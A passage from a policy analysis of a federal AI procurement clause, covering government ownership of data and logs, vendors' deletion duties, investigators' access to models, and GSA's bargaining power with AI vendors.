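Among the police systems, Axon's Draft One fits the clause most clearly, because an LLM writes the reports. If a police force bought it under the clause, the government would own the first draft. The draft might still be deleted, because the June version lets vendors keep government data only when reasonably necessary, and Axon could argue that the draft is no longer needed once an officer has copied the text. California's requirement to keep the first draft rules out that argument.

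### Deletion and later investigations

Certified deletion solves a problem Syracuse has with Flock, which keeps its rights over the city's anonymized data after the contract ends. But requiring deletion can also destroy evidence. If a benefits office's contract ends in June and a claimant appeals in October, the vendor may already have erased the logs needed to explain the decision.

The agency can avoid this, because the March draft required deletion "unless otherwise directed in writing by the Government" and gave agencies tools to export their data. Federal records law also requires agencies to preserve records of their decisions. But an official has to act before the contract ends, and Austin's missed data pulls show how easily officials can fail to do so.

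The 90-day rule for logs offers little help. In the March text, the period runs from the date of a security incident, not from its discovery. If an incident happens on 1 March, the minimum period ends on 30 May. If the agency first notices the incident on 10 June, the vendor may have already deleted the logs. An unfair or wrong decision is usually not a security incident, so the rule would not protect the records behind it.

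The deletion requirement also covers custom developments, including any model fine-tuned for the agency. Unless the agency has taken a copy, nobody can run that version again to test a disputed decision. Even with a copy, the agency may need the vendor's base model to run it. Canada's directive, which requires departments to keep every released version, avoids part of this problem.

The certificate itself is only the vendor's word, because the March draft gave the government no right to inspect the vendor's servers.

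### Owning the data without seeing the model

An agency that owns the inputs and outputs has the data for tests like the ones Michigan ran on Epic's scores, and the government may also run automated tests on the LLM it has bought. The March draft added a summary of the steps between a question and an answer, including which model handled the request and which sources it used. This summary would help an investigator, although a model's summary of its own steps may not reflect what it did.

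None of this shows how the model was built. The June draft provides for documents such as system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and known limits, but not for the weights or the code. Casper and colleagues' case against relying on black-box tests is strongest for large general-purpose models, the only kind the clause has covered since June. The clause expressly excuses vendors from disclosing the inner workings of these models.

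Few agencies could do much with the weights of a large model, so the loss may be small in practice. A greater obstacle may be the March draft's limit on disclosure. The draft barred the government from disclosing a vendor's confidential documents without a specific legal requirement. If the final clause keeps that sentence, an agency might be unable to show the documents to an independent auditor who could understand them.

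### What the retreat says about bargaining power

GSA made its largest concessions on the vendors' own property, agreeing to protect their models, source code and earlier content. It kept most of its claims to the government's data. Vendors did not win the right to train on that data, and PSC's request to narrow the ownership terms seems to have brought only changes to definitions. The result is close to what the arguments about price and secrecy support, which is that the buyer should own the logs and the vendor should keep the model.

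It is hard to tell how much of the retreat was due to pressure. Some of the March terms were hard to apply. A contractor would have struggled, for example, to prove that a product had no foreign components. Civil liberties groups also opposed the "unbiased AI principles", so that change was not due to vendors alone. The administration's wish to adopt AI quickly did give vendors a clear advantage, because an agency under orders to buy soon cannot easily threaten to walk away. BSA appealed to the goal of quick adoption when it told GSA that the clause would "thwart this important objective".

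In late October, GSA obtained a 40% discount on usage of Anthropic's Claude models with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). This is weak evidence that the government's size gives it bargaining power, because vendors may offer discounts to win customers who will later find it costly to leave. Low prices also don't ensure that logs are preserved.

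GSA can still rescind the clause, and formal rulemaking will bring another round of comments. Cities have less to offer vendors than GSA does, and the clause does not cover the cameras many cities rent. But a vendor that has accepted federal ownership of logs and a ban on training will find it harder to tell a city that such terms are impossible.
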